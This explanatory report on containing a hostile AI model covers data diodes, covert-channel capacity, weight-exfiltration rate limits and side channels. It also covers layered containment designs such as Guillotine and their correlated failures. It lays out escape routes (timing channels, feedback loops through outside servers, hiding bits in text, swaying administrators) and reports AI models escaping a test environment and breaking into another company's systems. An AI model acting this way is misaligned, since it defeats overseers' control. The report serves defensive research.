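Ordinary acknowledgements leak information through their timing. Suppose the quickest acknowledgement takes one millisecond. A hostile program on the secret side can acknowledge a message after one millisecond to signal a 0 or after two to signal a 1, and an accomplice on the open side can read the bits from the delays. Kang and Moskowitz's formula gives this channel a capacity of almost 700 bits per second. Using more delay lengths raises the capacity to close to 1,000.

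The Pump puts a trusted buffer between the two sides. When a message arrives from the open network, the Pump stores it and sends an acknowledgement without waiting for the secret side to collect the message. The secret side can still affect the timing of acknowledgements by leaving messages uncollected until the buffer is full, because the Pump must then wait for space before it can accept and acknowledge another message.

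To counter this, the Pump adds a random delay to each acknowledgement. It adjusts the average delay so that the open side sends messages about as fast as the secret side has recently been collecting them. In normal use, the buffer rarely fills and the delays barely slow traffic. A hostile program that stalls to fill the buffer also raises the average delay, which slows the acknowledgements it is trying to use as signals.

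Kang and Moskowitz conclude that a Pump with room for *n* messages leaks at most 1/*n* as much as ordinary acknowledgements could. With room for 100 messages, the limit falls from 1,000 bits per second to 10. Their conclusion is partly a judgement, because they did not fully analyse the case where a hostile program ignores the buffer and signals by shifting the average itself. They wrote that a full analysis would be complicated but that they "feel" the same limit holds.

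At 10 bits per second, copying a terabyte of model weights would take about 25,000 years, though a short message would still get through quickly. The Pump's limit also depends on its software working correctly, whereas no software can make a diode send data backwards.

### Secrecy and integrity

Two sets of rules from the 1970s help decide which way a channel should point. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, at the American research organisation MITRE, wrote theirs to protect secrets. Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, wrote his a few years later to protect integrity, meaning that data and programs stay correct and free of tampering. Both sets of rules give every program and file a level.

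- Under Bell–LaPadula, a program may read only files at or below its own level of secrecy, and write only to files at or above it.
- Under Biba, a program may read only files at or above its own level of integrity, and write only to files at or below it.

Bell–LaPadula bans writing downwards even though a person with access to secrets often has good reason to write something that isn't secret. Without the ban, a malicious program running with that person's permissions could copy the secrets into an open file. Under these rules information can only move towards greater secrecy. Biba's rules only let it move from more trustworthy places to less trustworthy ones, so a bad file from the office network never reaches the reactor controls.

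A diode enforces either set of rules between two networks. Story and den Besten explain that when software has already failed, a secret system that information cannot leave still keeps its secrets, even if an attacker has taken it over. Likewise, a less trustworthy system cannot corrupt a trustworthy one if it cannot send it any information. The Pump satisfies Bell–LaPadula only approximately, because each acknowledgement carries a little information from the secret side to the open one. Kang and Moskowitz admit that this breaks the rules "in a subtle manner".

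For an AI vault, the Bell–LaPadula and Biba rules conflict. The weights are its keepers' most secret asset, so Bell–LaPadula allows data only to enter the vault. If the keepers also want to protect the model from tampering, the vault has the highest integrity level and Biba allows data only to leave, so a vault that obeyed both rules would have no channels.

The conflict disappears if the keepers regard the model as hostile, but the result is no more useful. The model's output then has the lowest integrity, and the outside world needs protection from it. Biba's rules and Bell–LaPadula's now both let the model read anything but send nothing out. Every useful vault must therefore break at least one of the rules somewhere, and its keepers have to choose where and what checks to put there.

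### Inward, outward and in a loop

The windowless room in the first section has one hatch for incoming disks and another for outgoing paper. The keepers could replace either or both with a diode.

**An inward diode** carries data and software in through a fibre, while answers still leave on paper, so the model has no electronic route for sending out its weights. It can still receive a poisoned update or a message from an accomplice, because the diode carries whatever anyone puts into it. The one-way link also means that keepers on the sending side cannot tell whether the computers in the room are still running, and that the model cannot request a document nobody thought to send.

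Srinivasan and Vasu (2026), in *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing*, propose an AI terminal of this kind, which receives data by broadcast or through a diode and has no network connection for sending. They argue that a remote attacker cannot reach it. This is partly true by definition, because they count anyone who transmits false radio signals to the terminal as a physical attacker, even from a long distance. They acknowledge that harmful data could still arrive through the permitted channel, and they propose checking a digital signature on every packet. A signature shows who approved the data, so the terminal's safety still depends on the signer's judgement and the security of the key. They consider attacks by outsiders but not a hostile model inside the terminal.

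With an **outward diode**, the model's answers leave through the fibre and questions come in on disks. Nobody outside can use the fibre to tamper with the model. The keepers can also stream a log of the model's activity to a computer outside, and the model cannot change an entry once it has crossed.

However, the weights can also leave through an outward diode. BAE Systems sells a diode that runs at up to 10 gigabits per second, which could transmit a terabyte of weights in about 13 minutes. An outward diode on a vault therefore needs a cap on its data rate or some other check on what passes through.

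An outward diode prevents a hostile model from learning from its attempts. Suppose an attack on an outside computer takes six steps, and the model knows ten possible ways to do each step, only one of which works. If it gets a reply after every attempt, it needs at most 60 attempts, ten for each step. Without replies, it has to choose all six correctly in advance, and a single sequence has a one in a million chance of working. The model could send all million sequences, which is another reason to cap the transmission rate. In practice its odds would be worse, because it probably wouldn't have a complete list of the options for a computer it had never seen.

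The model could get around the lack of replies by sending out a program that makes the 60 attempts itself, if something on the outside ran it. Stuxnet was a self-contained program of this kind. But a model behind an outward diode would have to write such a program without ever learning how an earlier version had performed.

**A pair of diodes.** With one diode pointing in and another pointing out, the room no longer needs either hatch. An inspector can verify that each diode is strictly one-way, but together they may still form a two-way connection, depending on what happens outside.

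Suppose the model can request software packages through the outward diode, and a server outside fetches each package from the internet and returns it through the inward one. The model can now ask for something, look at what comes back and ask again. If the server also returns error messages, or can be induced to contact other computers, the model again needs only 60 attempts instead of a million. Both diodes still work perfectly, but the server, which is ordinary software connected to both, completes the feedback loop.

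Replacing the server with a person slows the loop and lets someone think about each request. It does not break the loop, because any question the person writes after reading an answer is also a reply to the model. At one exchange a day, 60 attempts would take two months, which is a real obstacle, especially if the person becomes suspicious in the first week. The keepers could do better by writing a batch of questions before reading any of the answers, and restoring the model from an earlier copy between batches. The model would then get no feedback within a batch and keep no memory of it afterwards, although the next batch of questions might still reveal something about how people had reacted to the last.

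A Pump sends data one way and acknowledgements back the other way. If it points into the vault, the acknowledgements give the model a slow way to send messages out. If it points outward, the model learns from them that its messages are arriving, and an accomplice outside could reply by varying their timing.

### What a diode leaves open

A diode restricts which way data can travel but does not filter its content. Stevens warned in 1999 that viruses could enter a secret network through an inward diode and destroy or alter the data there, even though they could not send anything back. An outward diode will likewise let out harmful answers along with useful ones.

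The receiving software is exposed to attack because it has to process whatever comes through. With an inward diode, that software runs inside the vault. Story and den Besten count 3,592 lines of code in lidi, but it also relies on 887,355 lines that other people wrote. Their own program has 1,887 lines and needs only Python's standard library. A flaw in any of this code could let a carefully constructed message take over the receiving computer. The vault's keepers therefore have to consider the software when they assess the risk of tampering, even though the direction of data flow doesn't depend on it.

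A diode also has no effect on any other path into or out of the room, so one on the network cable at Natanz would probably not have stopped Stuxnet. A 2022 draft of the NRC's guidance calls diodes an important part of an acceptable defence but not adequate by themselves. It lists ways round them: compromised suppliers, portable drives and devices, wireless connections, and people who are physically present.

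In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Dutta argues in *How Data Diodes Could Have Stopped the OpenAI–Hugging Face AI Breakout* that a diode-based design would have blocked the attack "at every stage". Dutta is a product marketing manager at OPSWAT, which sells diodes, and based the argument on a comparison on paper rather than a test.

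Some of this argument is convincing. The models got out through a software proxy that was supposed to give them access only to approved packages. With a fibre that carried packages in and nothing out, they would have had no such proxy to exploit and no way to send the commands they needed to break into another company's servers.

But Dutta's remedy is a "fully islanded environment with no physical path out", to which a diode delivers approved software. Removing the path out would have stopped this escape, and an air gap with hand-carried disks would have removed it too. The diode makes deliveries faster and avoids a drive that travels back. An outward diode, like the one OPSWAT recommends for sending operational data to other networks, would not by itself have kept the models' data in. Dutta also doesn't say how the test results would have reached the researchers. If the results had left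 through a second diode, the protection would have depended on whether anything outside could turn the models' output into new input.

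## How much can leak through a slow or hidden channel?

The designers of the Pump calculated an upper limit on how much its acknowledgements could leak, but did not promise to eliminate the leak. Engineers treat most hidden channels the same way. The upper limit is a channel's capacity, the highest rate at which a sender can get information through while keeping errors as rare as the receiver likes.

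For a signal sent through background noise, the capacity in bits per second is

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

where B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, S is the power of the signal and N is the power of the noise. If the band is 10,000 hertz wide and the signal is as strong as the noise, the capacity is 10,000 bits per second. If the noise becomes 100 times stronger, the capacity falls to about 144. No method of encoding can beat this limit, so a defender can rely on it without knowing how clever the sender is.

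### Why engineers set limits

Lampson had judged total isolation impractical, and Moskowitz and Kang (1994) argue in *Covert Channels* that practical systems will never be entirely free of hidden channels. In one of their examples, every user of a shared database votes on each change, and a single objection blocks it. A hostile program that can read secrets can signal one bit per vote by objecting or staying silent. Random objections from the other users would mask some of its signals. By their formulas, if there are 13 other users and each objects 10% of the time, the channel's capacity falls to about 0.15 bits per vote. But an honest user would then have to submit a change almost five times, on average, before it goes through.

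The US Defense Department put numbers on tolerable leakage in its 1985 criteria for secure computers, known as the Orange Book. The book's *A Guideline on Covert Channels* gives three thresholds:

- Above 100 bits per second, a channel's rate is "high", because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed.
- Below 1 bit per second, a channel is acceptable in most settings.
- Where possible, the system should be able to record the use of any channel that may exceed one bit in ten seconds.

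These numbers are guidance. The formal requirements for the higher security classes oblige developers to search for covert channels and measure or estimate the maximum rate of each, but they set no limit on that rate. Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, describe the 1-bit threshold as binding, which is stricter than the text.

Proctor and Neumann thought even that was too lenient. A channel of 1 bit per second passes almost 4 megabytes a year, and adding noise only delays the spy. They imagined a channel that delivers one bit every 17 minutes and gets a quarter of them wrong. A spy who repeatedly received the answer to a yes-or-no question over this channel could be 99% sure of it after about five hours. They wanted designers to remove covert channels altogether by giving each level of secrecy its own processor. An air-gapped vault does something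 like this, but its operators still need a channel to receive the AI's answers.

They did accept slow leaks in a few cases, such as when a secret expires before it can get out. Model weights may be such a secret, since a model loses much of its value as newer ones overtake it.

### What a rate limit protects

The size of the weights also helps the defender, as Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argued in 2024. If the only cable out of a building can carry 100 gigabytes a day, a thief who controls every computer inside still cannot send out more than that each day.

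A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, is 560 billion bits. At 5,000 bits per second (5 kbit/s), it would take 112 million seconds to send, or about three and a half years. The same calculation gives very different results for small files:

| What leaves | 1 bit/s | 5 kbit/s | 10 kbit/s | 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit encryption key | 4 minutes | 0.05 seconds | 0.03 seconds | under 1 millisecond |
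| Page of text (2,000 characters) | 4.4 hours | 3 seconds | 1.6 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| 70-billion-parameter model | 18,000 years | 3.5 years | 1.8 years | 6.5 days |
| One terabyte | 250,000 years | 51 years | 25 years | 93 days |

*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* points out that a company that sells access to its model cannot set a very low limit on outgoing data, because the limit has to leave room for everything its customers receive. At 100 gigabytes a day, a terabyte of weights could leave in ten days. Such limits still have some value, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) note in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* that Anthropic includes them in its ASL-3 security measures. A vault that serves a few dozen researchers could set a limit thousands of times lower.

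The keepers could also compress answers before sending them out. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, used a language model to compress chatbot text to about a tenth of its size without losing anything. When they had the model shorten its answers before compression, solutions to competition maths problems shrank to 3 or 4% of their original size. The keepers can then lower the limit on outgoing data by the same factor, which slows a thief more than it slows users because weights are generally harder to compress than text.

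### Compression and smaller models

A thief can compress a model's weights much further than a company normally would, because the thief doesn't need the compressed copy to run efficiently and can repair the damage after stealing it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes compressing a model of 1.5 billion parameters from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, then training it further on about 0.01% as much text as its makers had used. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%.

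A model with 7 billion parameters did worse, with its score falling from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per parameter, but it had received only a twentieth as much repair training. The experiments therefore don't establish that a thief could compress a large model this much with little loss of performance, but a defender should probably assume that a thief could.

At 1.15 bits per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter model in the table would take about six months to transmit at 5 kbit/s, instead of three and a half years. Brown and colleagues also suggest that a model of this size might remain usable if compressed to 0.1 bits per parameter, which would reduce the time to 16 days. They based this on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and did not test whether the model still worked.

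They also estimated the chance of a successful theft from a commercial service. In their example, the thief hides pieces of a 1.8-trillion-parameter model in text sent to 200,000 customer accounts, and the company has a 0.1% chance per day of noticing. Without compression, the theft takes 6,000 days and succeeds with probability 0.999⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. If the thief compresses the weights 32-fold, it takes 188 days and the probability rises to 83%. Keeping the daily chance at 0.1% favors the thief, because the compression has to run on the company's own servers, where somebody might notice it.

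A thief might instead settle for a distilled model, a smaller one trained to imitate the original. Sending out a distilled model of 7 billion parameters at 5 kbit/s would take about 130 days at one byte per parameter, or 19 days if compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter. It would probably be much less capable than the original. Someone would also have to train it inside the vault, using computing time that the keepers could track.

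The keepers should therefore base the limit on the smallest file worth stealing, and revisit it as methods improve. Sarbakysh and Moskvin saw a similar problem when they tested limits meant to prevent training across several computers. A training method designed for slow connections cut the traffic between two machines from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes.

### Short messages

Capacity is a long-run average, so it can be a poor guide to the danger of a short message. Moskowitz and Kang describe a channel that takes one second to send its first bit, two for the second, four for the third, and so on, doubling each time. The average rate falls towards zero, so the channel's capacity is exactly zero, but it still delivers four bits without error in the first 15 seconds.

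They proposed adding a "small message criterion", which specifies how many bits may leak, in what time and with what accuracy. For an AI vault, this limit would be separate from the one that protects the weights, and much harder to meet. To keep a 256-bit key from leaking in full within a year, the operators would have to limit the channel to less than one bit every 34 hours. It would be easier to keep the key away from the model, or to change the key every day.

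A few bits can also be more useful to a receiver who already knows a lot. Rinberg and colleagues had a small model attempt each problem and then send a larger model ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt. Among the problems that the small model had failed and the larger one could solve, the ten bits of answers let the small model solve 23–72% on easier tests and 7–38% on harder ones.

However, the small model did nearly as well on most of the tests when it answered its own questions, so much of the improvement did not come from the ten bits. The larger model also had access to the correct solutions when it replied, which it would not have in real use.

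Rinberg and colleagues suggest a layered arrangement in which the most capable model sends out only yes-or-no answers and a weaker model outside writes the full response. This would make a very low output limit more practical, but they acknowledge that an adversary could use the same method to get more out of every bit.

### Radio, sound, heat, light and power

A limit on the official cable does not restrict signals that leave some other way. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, surveys the other physical routes in *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026). The figures below are orders of magnitude from that survey, and some are estimates rather than measurements.

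| Channel | Approximate rate | Range | Needs added hardware inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | 100 kbit/s | Metres, including through a concrete wall | No |
| Power cables | 1 kbit/s, or several Mbit/s with added hardware | Along the cable | Only for the higher rate |
| Magnetic fields | Tens of bits per second | About a metre | No |
| Sound in air | 100 kbit/s | Several metres | Yes |
| Sound through metal | Several Mbit/s | Centimetres in tests | Yes |
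| Electrical signals in cooling water | Hundreds of kbit/s (estimated) | Metres | Yes |
| Light in a hidden fibre | Mbit/s or more (estimated) | Kilometres | Yes |
| Heat | Too slow for the survey to address | Not given | Not given |

Most of the fastest channels need a transmitter hidden in the building. A hostile model with no accomplice to plant one would have to use the equipment already there, so radio and power cables are the main concern. It would also need someone nearby to receive the signal. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the American policy institute IAPS, judges that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against attacks that measure its emissions, though outside researchers cannot easily check because the designs are secret.

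The capacity formula helps explain why shielding and distance work as defences. Shielding weakens the signal that gets out. To limit a leak over a one-gigahertz radio band to 1 kbit/s, the defender must keep the signal below about a millionth of the noise. Some existing enclosures weaken radio signals by a factor of ten billion, which would be ample, but an enclosure for AI computers also needs openings for air, power and fibre. In open air, doubling the distance cuts a radio signal's power to a quarter and, once the signal is well below the noise, cuts the capacity by nearly as much. The control zones around American cipher machines relied on this effect.

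Filters on the power cables block high frequencies, but they must pass the mains frequency and usually pass some frequencies well above it. If the remaining band is 10,000 hertz wide and the signal is as strong as the noise, each cable can still carry 10 kbit/s. A group of eight racks may have 64 such cables, which together could carry 640 kbit/s, or a terabyte in about five months. The vault therefore needs a limit on the total leak rate as well as on each channel.

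The defender can reduce the rest by adding noise. Noise normally makes it harder for the defender's sensors to detect a hidden signal, but the defender generated this noise, so they know its exact pattern and can subtract it from the recording. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects this to limit each cable to tens of bits per second.

### MIRI's proposal to tolerate a small leak

The MIRI survey is part of a proposal for checking compliance with a future treaty on AI. Inspectors from one country monitor the official cables of a data centre in another to learn what its computers are doing, and the data centre's owner may try to get data around the monitors. The proposal allows a hidden leak of a few kilobits per second, on the grounds that this is too slow for large-scale training and for moving large models. Allowing this leak makes the defences much cheaper.

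Inspectors would put a metal enclosure around each group of eight racks in an existing building, with noise generators and sensors inside and filters on the power cables. Cooling water would fall through open air at one point to break the path for sound. Guards would watch the building, and inspectors would open some of the machines without warning.

The parts cost an estimated $35,000 to $150,000 per group, or 0.1–0.5% of the price of the racks. This excludes guards and inspections, and taking ten racks apart could destroy hardware worth tens of millions of dollars.

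Ten racks is also a small sample. If 10% of the racks contain a hidden device and inspectors never miss one, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If only 1% do, the chance is below 10%, and the inspectors would need to take apart 299 racks to raise it to 95%. The proposal leaves open whether full teardowns favour the defender.

The design took three weeks of research and still needs a prototype and adversarial testing. It also assumes that the owner stops cheating if the risk of being caught is high. That is reasonable for a government that wants to stay in a treaty, but a thief who needs to succeed only once may not care about being discovered afterwards. But a vault's keepers control their own building and can inspect equipment before installing it, which the treaty inspectors could not do. The shielding and filters may therefore suit a vault well, but tolerating a leak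 of 5 kbit/s would let a key out almost immediately.

### Oxford's gateway for the official cable

The official cable has to carry real traffic, so it needs a different defence. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a gateway for it in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The design is also meant for treaty inspections.

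All traffic between the data centre and the outside passes through the gateway, which does three things:

1. It overwrites the parts of each packet's header that a sender could use to hide a message. Where the new values must be unpredictable, the owner and the inspectors generate them jointly, so neither side can choose them.
2. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries much less information.
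3. It calculates a hash of the contents, a short fingerprint that changes if the contents do, and sends only the hashes to the inspectors.

The inspectors can later pick a hash and require the owner to send the original data to a secure facility. The facility reruns the model on the same input and checks that the output matches. Neither side has to trust the other's processors, because optical splitters give each side a copy of the signals it needs to check.

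Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the owner of a data centre with 200,000 AI chips could still leak about 1 kbit a day by faking hardware failures and choosing when each answer breaks off. At that rate, a 256-bit key would leak in about five hours.

The model's answers are a much larger problem. Small rounding differences in the hardware prevent reruns from reproducing them exactly, so the inspectors have to tolerate some deviation. The owner could use this tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits in each token, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step. At 2,000 tokens per chip per second, this adds up to 40 Mbit/s, which is about 8,000 times the 5 kbit/s in MIRI's example and enough to send out a terabyte in less than three days. More exact reruns could reduce this rate, and some recent software already makes a model's output reproducible under fixed conditions.

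The design does not limit hidden messages coming in, and it assumes that data can leave only through the gateway. Nobody has yet tested the complete device. Cankaya and colleagues have run a software simulation at about 39 Mbit/s, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 Gbit/s (100,000 Mbit/s). They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months. For a data centre with 100,000 chips, they estimate that disks to store a year's outgoing traffic would cost no more than about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost.

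Rerunning the model can expose someone who tampers with its answers, but not a hostile model. If the model chose its words to carry a hidden message, an exact rerun would produce the same words and the check would pass. The keepers would then have to limit how much the model writes. Brown and colleagues cite research that hid up to five bits in each word of ordinary text. At that rate, ten printed 500-word pages a day could conceal 25,000 bits. Leaking a terabyte of weights this way would take almost 900,000 years, but the same pages could carry 97 encryption keys every day.

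## How would a layered container for a hostile AI work, and do its layers add up?

Every barrier described so far can fail, so designers usually combine several. An AI that gets through one barrier then still faces the others. This helps less if the barriers tend to fail together.

### Early proposals

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, wanted a container in which researchers could safely test an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person at most intellectual work. Their example is an AI that learns to play a Super Mario game and cares only about its score. Human players have found bugs that let them run their own code inside the game and set the score to its maximum. An AI with no hostility towards people might escape the game in the same way, and then break into the computer running it because that computer can record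 a larger number.

An air gap would keep this AI off the internet, but the AI could still falsify the test's records or hide data that survives until the next test. Babcock and colleagues therefore wanted a container that also protects the logs, lets researchers repeat a test exactly, and restores the hardware to a clean state after each test. Their design nests the barriers, so the AI can attack an outer layer only after breaking the inner ones. Alarms in the outer layers, where the AI can't easily study them, give staff a chance to shut the AI down before it gets further.

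*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) sorts barriers into five categories: physical isolation, restricted programming languages, operating-system sandboxes, virtual machines, and emulators that imitate a processor one instruction at a time. It recommends combining tools from different categories, because tools in the same category tend to share weaknesses. Every major sandbox and virtual machine that Babcock and colleagues checked had had a critical flaw discovered in the previous two years.

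They also expected competition to limit which safeguards developers would use. Restricting an AI to a few yes-or-no answers may be very safe, but a company racing its competitors would probably refuse.

Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, took nuclear power plants as a model. A reactor's physical design limits the chain reaction, emergency rods stop one that starts to grow, a concrete building holds in radioactive material, and distance protects the nearest cities. Turchin's container has four corresponding levels:

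1. The AI's own design limits what it will try to do.
2. Monitors shut it down if it starts improving itself or working against its keepers.
3. Isolation keeps it from reaching the outside world.
4. Emergency measures try to stop it after an escape.

Turchin multiplied the failure rates of the layers. Four layers that each fail 10% of the time would all fail once in 10,000. Even 30 weak measures, each with a 10% chance of stopping an escape, would all fail about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). But Turchin also reports the objection that an agent powerful enough to pass one stage may be able to pass them all. He concluded that such a container might hold an AI of roughly human ability but not a superintelligence, and that people should use even the weaker AI only a limited number of times.

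### Guillotine

In *Guillotine* (2025), Mickens, Radway and Netravali describe a container for a hostile model, down to the design of its processors. They have not built a prototype.

Guillotine gives the model and the hypervisor separate processor cores and separate memory, so that the small delays caused by sharing hardware can't leak information about the hypervisor to the model. The hypervisor's cores are wired to the model's side and can halt a model core, read and change its memory, run it one instruction at a time or switch it off, but no wire runs from the model's cores to the hypervisor's memory.

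The model can reach other devices only through ports, each of which is a permission to use one particular device. To read a file, for example:

1. The model's software writes a request in a small area of memory that both sides share, and signals a hypervisor core.
2. The hypervisor core examines the request and, if it is reasonable, reads the file from the disk.
3. The hypervisor core puts the result in the shared memory and signals back.

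The model never directly controls the disk, the network or the graphics chips that do most of a large model's calculations. Checking every exchange with those chips could be slow, and nobody knows how slow without a prototype.

The hypervisor also locks the memory that holds the model's program code, so the model's cores can't change this code or mark any other memory as code. This is meant to stop the model from rewriting itself into something more capable. The lock would be much less useful if the keepers also loaded an interpreter, a program that reads instructions as ordinary data and carries them out.

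Before the keepers load a model, their control console requires attestation, a cryptographic proof that the chips are genuine and run the approved hypervisor. Inspectors also check the machines for tampering and for extra hardware, which the model might have persuaded a technician to install. While the model runs, the console and the hypervisor cores exchange regular signals called heartbeats. If either side stops receiving them, the system goes offline, so a broken cable stops the model instead of leaving it unsupervised.

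Guillotine has six isolation levels:

| Level | What happens to the model |
|---|---|
| Standard | It runs and can use its ports, under monitoring |
| Probation | It runs with restricted inputs or outputs, closer logging, or both |
| Severed | It can use no ports, but the keepers can still examine it |
| Offline | The power is off and the cables are unplugged |
| Decapitation | The cables are damaged, so people must replace them before a restart |
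| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the equipment |

At the standard level, the model may have a network connection. The hypervisor identifies itself to every computer it contacts, so that the other side can treat the connection with suspicion. It also refuses connections from other Guillotine systems, so that models can't work together to improve themselves. Two models could probably still exchange messages through an ordinary server that both were allowed to use. A vault's operators would not give the model a network port.

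The stricter levels help only if someone or something notices a reason to use them. Guillotine gives this job to a misbehaviour detector, which is part of the trusted computing base even though its design is unspecified. Mickens and colleagues suggest that it could filter the model's inputs and outputs, or watch its internal calculations and interrupt dangerous ones. The hypervisor can read every number in the model's memory, a much better view than most monitors have. But Mickens and colleagues call current methods for interpreting these numbers fragile, and they don't explain how to build a detector that a capable model could not deceive.

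A legal layer surrounds the technical ones. Laws would require developers to run potentially dangerous models in containers of this kind. Inspectors would check the seals and kill switches on site, and companies that complied would face less liability if something went wrong. This layer is meant to stop companies from leaving out the technical ones to save money, and cannot hold a model by itself.

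### The vote of seven administrators

Seven administrators control Guillotine's isolation level. At least five must agree to loosen it, and at least three to tighten it. The rules are meant to favor safety even if the model has manipulated some of the administrators.

Corrupted administrators can force a decision if they have enough votes to reach the threshold, and can block one if the remaining honest administrators are too few to reach it.

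| Corrupted administrators | Can they loosen alone? | Can they block loosening? | Can they tighten alone? | Can they block tightening? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | No | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Three corrupted administrators need to win over two honest colleagues before they can loosen the container, and four need to win over one. If five are corrupted, the keepers lose control completely, because the two honest administrators are too few even to vote to shut the model down. The detector could still raise an alarm and trigger a stricter level, but the five could vote to reverse it unless the equipment had already been destroyed.

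Three corrupted administrators can also destroy the whole installation, which a rival state might want, because Mickens and colleagues set the same threshold for every tightening, including destruction. The keepers could require five votes for irreversible steps, but then three corrupted administrators could prevent the destruction of a model that was about to escape. With seven voters, the number needed to force a decision and the number needed to block it always add up to eight, so making it harder to force a decision makes it easier to block one.

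Suppose the model has a 10% chance of winning over each of seven administrators, independently of the others. It then has about a one in 5,700 chance of winning over at least five, and a 2.6% chance of winning over at least three. But the administrators work together, read the same reports and discuss the same decisions. If a single argument has even a 1% chance of persuading all seven, the chance of an improper loosening is more than 50 times as high as it would be if they were persuaded independently.

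Anyone who can unplug the control console can also take the system offline without a vote, because unplugging it interrupts the heartbeats.

### Multiplying the failure rates

The same problem affects the layers themselves. Suppose a container has three layers and each fails against 1% of attacks. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or once in a million.

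Now suppose a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that defeats all three layers at once, such as a flaw in a chip they share. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and its probability here is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001. The remaining failures are independent and add only 0.009³, less than one in a million, to that probability. The container therefore fails in about one in a thousand attacks, a thousand times the rate in the first calculation.

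A fourth layer that used the same chip would barely change this result. Halving the proportion of failures with a shared cause would halve the risk, even if each layer failed as often as before.

Layers can fail together even if they share no parts, because some attackers are much better than others. Suppose that 99% of attackers have a 0.5% chance of getting through any one of three layers, and the other 1% have a 50% chance. Each layer fails about 1% of the time overall, but all three fail together about once in 800 attacks (0.01 × 0.5³), almost always against a strong attacker. This is a milder form of the objection that Turchin reported. This problem is especially serious for a vault, because its keepers mainly need to know how the layers would do against one very capable attacker.

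The keepers can't easily settle the matter by testing. To be 95% confident that a layer fails less than 1% of the time, they would need about 300 test attacks without a failure. To be equally confident that the whole container fails less than once in a million attacks, they would need about three million. Butler and Finelli argue similarly in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when lives depend on software and the required reliability is extremely high. A failure rate of one in a million for a container would therefore almost certainly come from multiplying the failure rates of its layers rather than from testing the whole container.

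### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The best-known test of independence comes from ordinary software. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority answer. The method's supporters assumed that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

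Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million.

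Six of the versions never failed, and 23 were correct more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 tests. Independent failures would have produced only about 127 such tests, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two tests, eight versions failed together.

The students had made some of the same mistakes. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these. Shared teaching does not seem to explain the pattern, because the common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all appeared at both universities. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes on the same parts.

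An attack on a layered container succeeds only if every layer fails, so the most relevant figure is how often three versions all failed together. Knight and Leveson's tables imply that three versions picked at random would all fail on about one test in 900,000, on average, while a single version failed on about one in 1,400. Failure of all three was thus about 640 times rarer than failure of one. This is a large improvement, but if failures had been independent, all three would have failed together on only about one test in six billion, making joint failure about 4.5 million times rarer.

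A hostile model would probably do better than this, because it would choose its inputs deliberately. Once it found a fault that several layers shared, it could use that fault every time.

Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not apply to other programs. Theirs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students who wrote them had little professional experience. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. It used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the initial tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, against 115 expected. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake, calculating the circle through three points when they needed the smallest circle containing them.

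Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one very bad program accounts for more than half of the 387, and a group of three can easily outvote one bad program. Voting could not correct a mistake that at least two of the three programs shared, and the worst groups failed 419 times.

Ron and colleagues found that programs written by different coding agents often failed in the same way. In 87 of the 158 pairs where both programs failed at least once, the two failed exactly the same tests. If two AI agents each wrote one layer of a container, both layers might therefore have the same flaw.

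### When another layer makes things worse

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that more guards might produce less security. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, summarises the three reasons:

- **Common-mode error.** Each new guard might be working for the attackers, and one traitor may be able to defeat all the rest.
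- **Social shirking.** People take less care when they believe that somebody else will do the job.
- **Overcompensation.** Managers who feel safer may take greater risks.

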